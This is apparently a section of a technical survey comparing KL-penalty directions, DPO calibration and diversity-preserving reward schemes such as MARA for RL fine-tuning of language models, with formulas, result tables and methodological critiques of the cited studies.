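### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Slocum and colleagues tested the same kind of models on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. DPO worsened calibration relative to the supervised model. As α/β rose above 1, calibration error fell, eventually below the supervised model's. Accuracy stayed close to DPO's and was slightly higher when α/β was just above 1.

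The answers were single letters. For a one-token answer, a temperature on the whole answer is the same as a temperature on the token, so a DPO model with a suitable sampling temperature should in theory be just as well calibrated. The comparison does not include a DPO model with a fitted temperature or a larger β. It therefore confirms that a large α counteracts overconfidence, as expected from the formula, but is not evidence that this requires a new training method.

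### Forward KL in place of reverse KL

Another approach keeps one coefficient and changes the divergence. In 2023, *Beyond Reverse KL* did this for DPO, using a family called f-divergences:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Setting f(u) = u · log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. The family also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL from an equal mixture of the two. Part of the motivation for trying other divergences was reverse KL's reputation for concentrating probability on a single mode.

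Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They built a model that could write SQL queries in five styles, then trained copies of it with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty and sampled 32 answers to each question. Under reverse KL, most outputs fell into a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the original variety.

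In their main experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD, a set of SQL problems, and tested it on BIRD, on a second SQL set called Spider, and on mathematics. In the table, the single-answer score is for answers generated by taking the most likely token at each step, and the mathematics score is an average over six test sets with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
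|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward and reverse KL performed about equally on BIRD, the training task, but the forward KL model scored 5 points higher on Spider and 12 points higher on mathematics. These results are therefore better evidence about forgetting than about diversity on BIRD.

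Li and colleagues tuned the reverse KL penalty by trying several coefficients on BIRD. They chose 0.01 because above 0.02 the model learned no better than with no penalty. This makes their baseline stronger than most, though a coefficient chosen for BIRD may not be the best one for preserving mathematics. They also selected models by their pass@16 on BIRD, which somewhat inflates those scores.

Training on mathematics produced smaller differences. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score with many attempts was 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon. Average accuracy per attempt was 40.6%, 41.4% and 42.3%, respectively.

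### Different data behind the two penalties

The reverse KL and forward KL runs differ in more than the direction of the penalty. The reverse KL runs applied both the reward and the penalty to every prompt, using answers from the model being trained. For the forward KL runs, Li and colleagues first had the original model answer each prompt eight times. They put the prompts that Llama got right at least six times into a separate set, each with one correct answer from the original model. Training used only the forward KL on this set and only the reward on the remaining prompts.

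Minimizing forward KL on stored answers is equivalent to supervised training on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the method to experience replay, in which a model keeps training on earlier examples. The gain could therefore come from continued training on correct answers, much as mixing in pretraining text reduced forgetting in InstructGPT.

Another problem with the comparison is that the reverse KL runs may have followed the gradient of the forward KL. Li and colleagues say that these runs use the standard GRPO implementation, which often adds the k₃ estimate to the loss, and differentiating that estimate gives the forward KL gradient. If these runs added it to the loss, both penalties followed the forward KL gradient, and they differed mainly in the prompts and the source of the answers.

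The source of the answers could matter a great deal. Suppose one of the five styles has a probability of 20% under the reference but has fallen to 0.1% during training. A batch of 32 answers from the current model has only a 3% chance of including that style, so the penalty would have nothing to correct in most batches. One in five stored answers from the reference would still use that style.

Li and colleagues also varied how many prompts had a penalty, using the Jensen–Shannon version.

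| Prompts with a penalty | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 692 (right 8 times out of 8) | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| 2,248 (right at least 6 times) | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| 3,175 (right at least 5 times) | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| All 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

In the first three rows, the penalized prompts had no reward, while in the last row every prompt had both a penalty and a reward. That last run best preserved the ability to solve problems over many attempts but had the lowest single-answer score, so changing the divergence did not remove the trade-off. Even the smallest set of penalized prompts did better than training without a penalty on every measure here. A few hundred well-chosen prompts may be enough to preserve a large part of what the model could do. Isolating the effect of the KL direction would require applying reverse and forward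 KL to the same prompts with the same reward.

### The optimum under a forward KL penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the idea that a forward KL penalty naturally keeps a model diverse. They analyze an objective with reward and penalty on the same prompt:

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The optimum under a forward KL penalty has the form that Tang and Munos gave, β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)). If two answers have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, so the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy. A forward KL penalty is therefore no better than a reverse one at making an unusual correct proof as likely as a familiar one.

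When rewards differ, the strength of the penalty can matter more than its direction. Suppose the reference model uses five styles equally often, and one gets an average reward of 0.7 while the other four get 0.6.

| β | Reverse KL: best style | Reverse KL: each other style | Forward KL: best style | Forward KL: each other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 15% | 45% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.005% | 92% | 2% |
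| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.1, the forward KL optimum is slightly less diverse than the reverse KL optimum. At β = 0.01, it is more diverse, and 32 samples from it would include two or three answers in the other styles. At β = 0.001, both optima put nearly all their probability on the best style. GX-Chen and colleagues write on their project page that the forward KL target "may not be mass covering".

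They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, for general rewards, the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target. The usual intuition about forward KL comes from fitting a model to a given distribution, so it may not apply once the objective includes a reward.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to from their summaries. Li and colleagues used no reward on the prompts where they applied a forward KL penalty. The optimum on those prompts is the distribution of the stored correct answers for any value of β, so their method covers the reference model's correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL combined with a reward does not guarantee this coverage.

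Li and colleagues blame the collapse to one style on reverse KL's tendency to seek a single mode, but this explanation is disputed. If all five styles were equally successful, the reverse KL optimum would keep each at its original share, so the collapse would have to come from the training process, such as random drift between equally good answers. If one style was even slightly more successful, a coefficient of 0.01 could explain the collapse without any failure of training. Measuring each style's success rate before training would help settle which explanation is right.

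### Higher rewards for rare good answers

Since neither direction of KL evens out good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference, called the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

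r_new(y) = r(z) + β · log[ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The added term is larger for answers that the reference rarely gives. In the target distribution, the new reward is divided by β and exponentiated, which turns the added term into π_ref(z)/π_ref(y). Multiplying by π_ref(y) cancels the reference's preference:

π_ref(y) · exp( r_new(y)/β ) = π_ref(z) · exp( r(z)/β )

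The right-hand side is the same for every good answer, so all of them end up equally likely. The next table applies this to the earlier proofs at β = 0.1.

| Proof | Reference | Original reward | Ordinary target | New reward | MARA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 15% | 1 | 93.7% | 1 | 50% |
| Unusual | 1% | 1 | 6.2% | 1.27 | 50% |
| Wrong | 84% | 0 | 0.02% | 0 | 0.01% |

The unusual proof needs a bonus of only 0.27 points. At β = 0.01 the bonus would be 0.027, and the two correct proofs would still be equally likely. Like SAGE, the method has the same effect as changing the reference model, but it gives the bonus only to answers that have passed the threshold, which no choice of β can do.

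A target that gives every good text equal probability favors ideas that can be worded in more ways. If one proof has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the first is 100 times as likely. The bonus also grows with length. An answer whose log-probability is 200 nats below the anchor's would gain 20 points at β = 0.1, which could encourage long or odd answers if the reward model wrongly rates them as good. A small β limits the bonus but also weakens the objective's resistance to random drift.

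### Tests of MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues made the clearest comparison with a tuned β, using a task of choosing between 1 and 2. At similar rates of correctly formatted answers, MARA produced a more even mix of the two numbers than ordinary training did with forward or reverse KL at any β they tried from 0.001 to 0.1. This is the comparison needed, but they made it on a task with only two valid answers.

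In a more realistic task, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward. They then tested it on prompts chosen to invite varied answers, and a different reward model scored the responses. RLOO is the most direct baseline because it is a policy-gradient method, like the algorithm whose reward MARA changed. "Distinct answers" estimates how many of 10 responses differ in substance.

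| Training | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had higher test rewards and more distinct answers than either baseline. Its lead over RLOO was clearer with forward KL than with reverse KL, where it was small compared with the standard errors (about 0.1 for test reward and 0.24 for distinct answers). Embedding distance did not improve, and every trained model had a lower distance than the starting model. The results for this task do not include a sweep over β, so a better-chosen β might have closed some of the gap.

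In a third experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a method for training models that write molecules as strings of text. REINVENT multiplies the reward by a setting called sigma, which therefore works like 1/β. The main results use a sigma of 128, and an appendix gives results for 256 and 512. The table gives the number of unique high-reward molecules found on two tasks.

| Task and reward threshold | REINVENT, sigma 128 | MARA, sigma 128 | REINVENT, best sigma | MARA, best sigma |
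|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthesis, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 6,746 | 6,834 |
| General synthesis, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| One reaction type, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 5,544 | 5,635 |
| One reaction type, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 1,488 | 1,404 |

At a sigma of 128, MARA found more molecules than the other method in all four cases. When each method used its best sigma, MARA's lead shrank in two cases and reversed in one, so part of its apparent advantage came from comparing both methods at a sigma that suited MARA better. Most of these differences are within the noise, since the standard deviations across five seeds were up to 407 molecules.

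### Protection of diversity outside the penalty

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also changes the reward, but divides it by the model's current probability for the outcome, p(o):

E[ r(o) / p(o) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term equals the sum of all rewards, which does not depend on the model as long as every rewarded outcome has nonzero probability. Treating r(o)/p(o) as a fixed reward for each sample, as policy-gradient methods normally do, still gives a useful training signal. The average update then increases Σ r(o) · log p(o), which is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

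Suppose only two outcomes are possible, both earn a reward of 1, and the reference favors the first by 15 to 1. With no KL penalty, this method gives each outcome 50%. The split is 53% to 47% at β = 0.1 and 70% to 30% at β = 1. Raising β makes the split less even here because the reward term alone would make the outcomes equally likely. The paper therefore describes the penalty as interpolating between reward-proportional behavior and the reference, and no longer serving to prevent collapse.

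The scaling also counteracts random drift, whereas MARA relies on the KL penalty alone to do this. If an outcome's probability halves, its scaled reward doubles the next time the model samples it. MARA's bonus depends on the fixed reference, so it doesn't change as an answer becomes rarer.

Making probability proportional to reward can lower quality when most outcomes are mediocre. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and 99 others have rewards of 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only 9% of the probability. MARA avoids this if its threshold excludes the weaker outcomes. Ordinary KL regularization with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference would give the best outcome 99%. A tuned β could therefore be better when quality matters more than variety.

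In distribution matching, choosing a target distribution and training the model to match it are separate problems. A diverse target is of little use if the model learns only one of its peaks, a weakness that *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that minimizing a true forward KL toward the target amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from it. With a language model, one cannot draw those samples directly, but one can approximate them by generating many answers and training on the good ones. To give rare good answers more weight than the model's own sampling does, one must also reweight the answers that are kept, which is possible only for answers the model has generated at least once.
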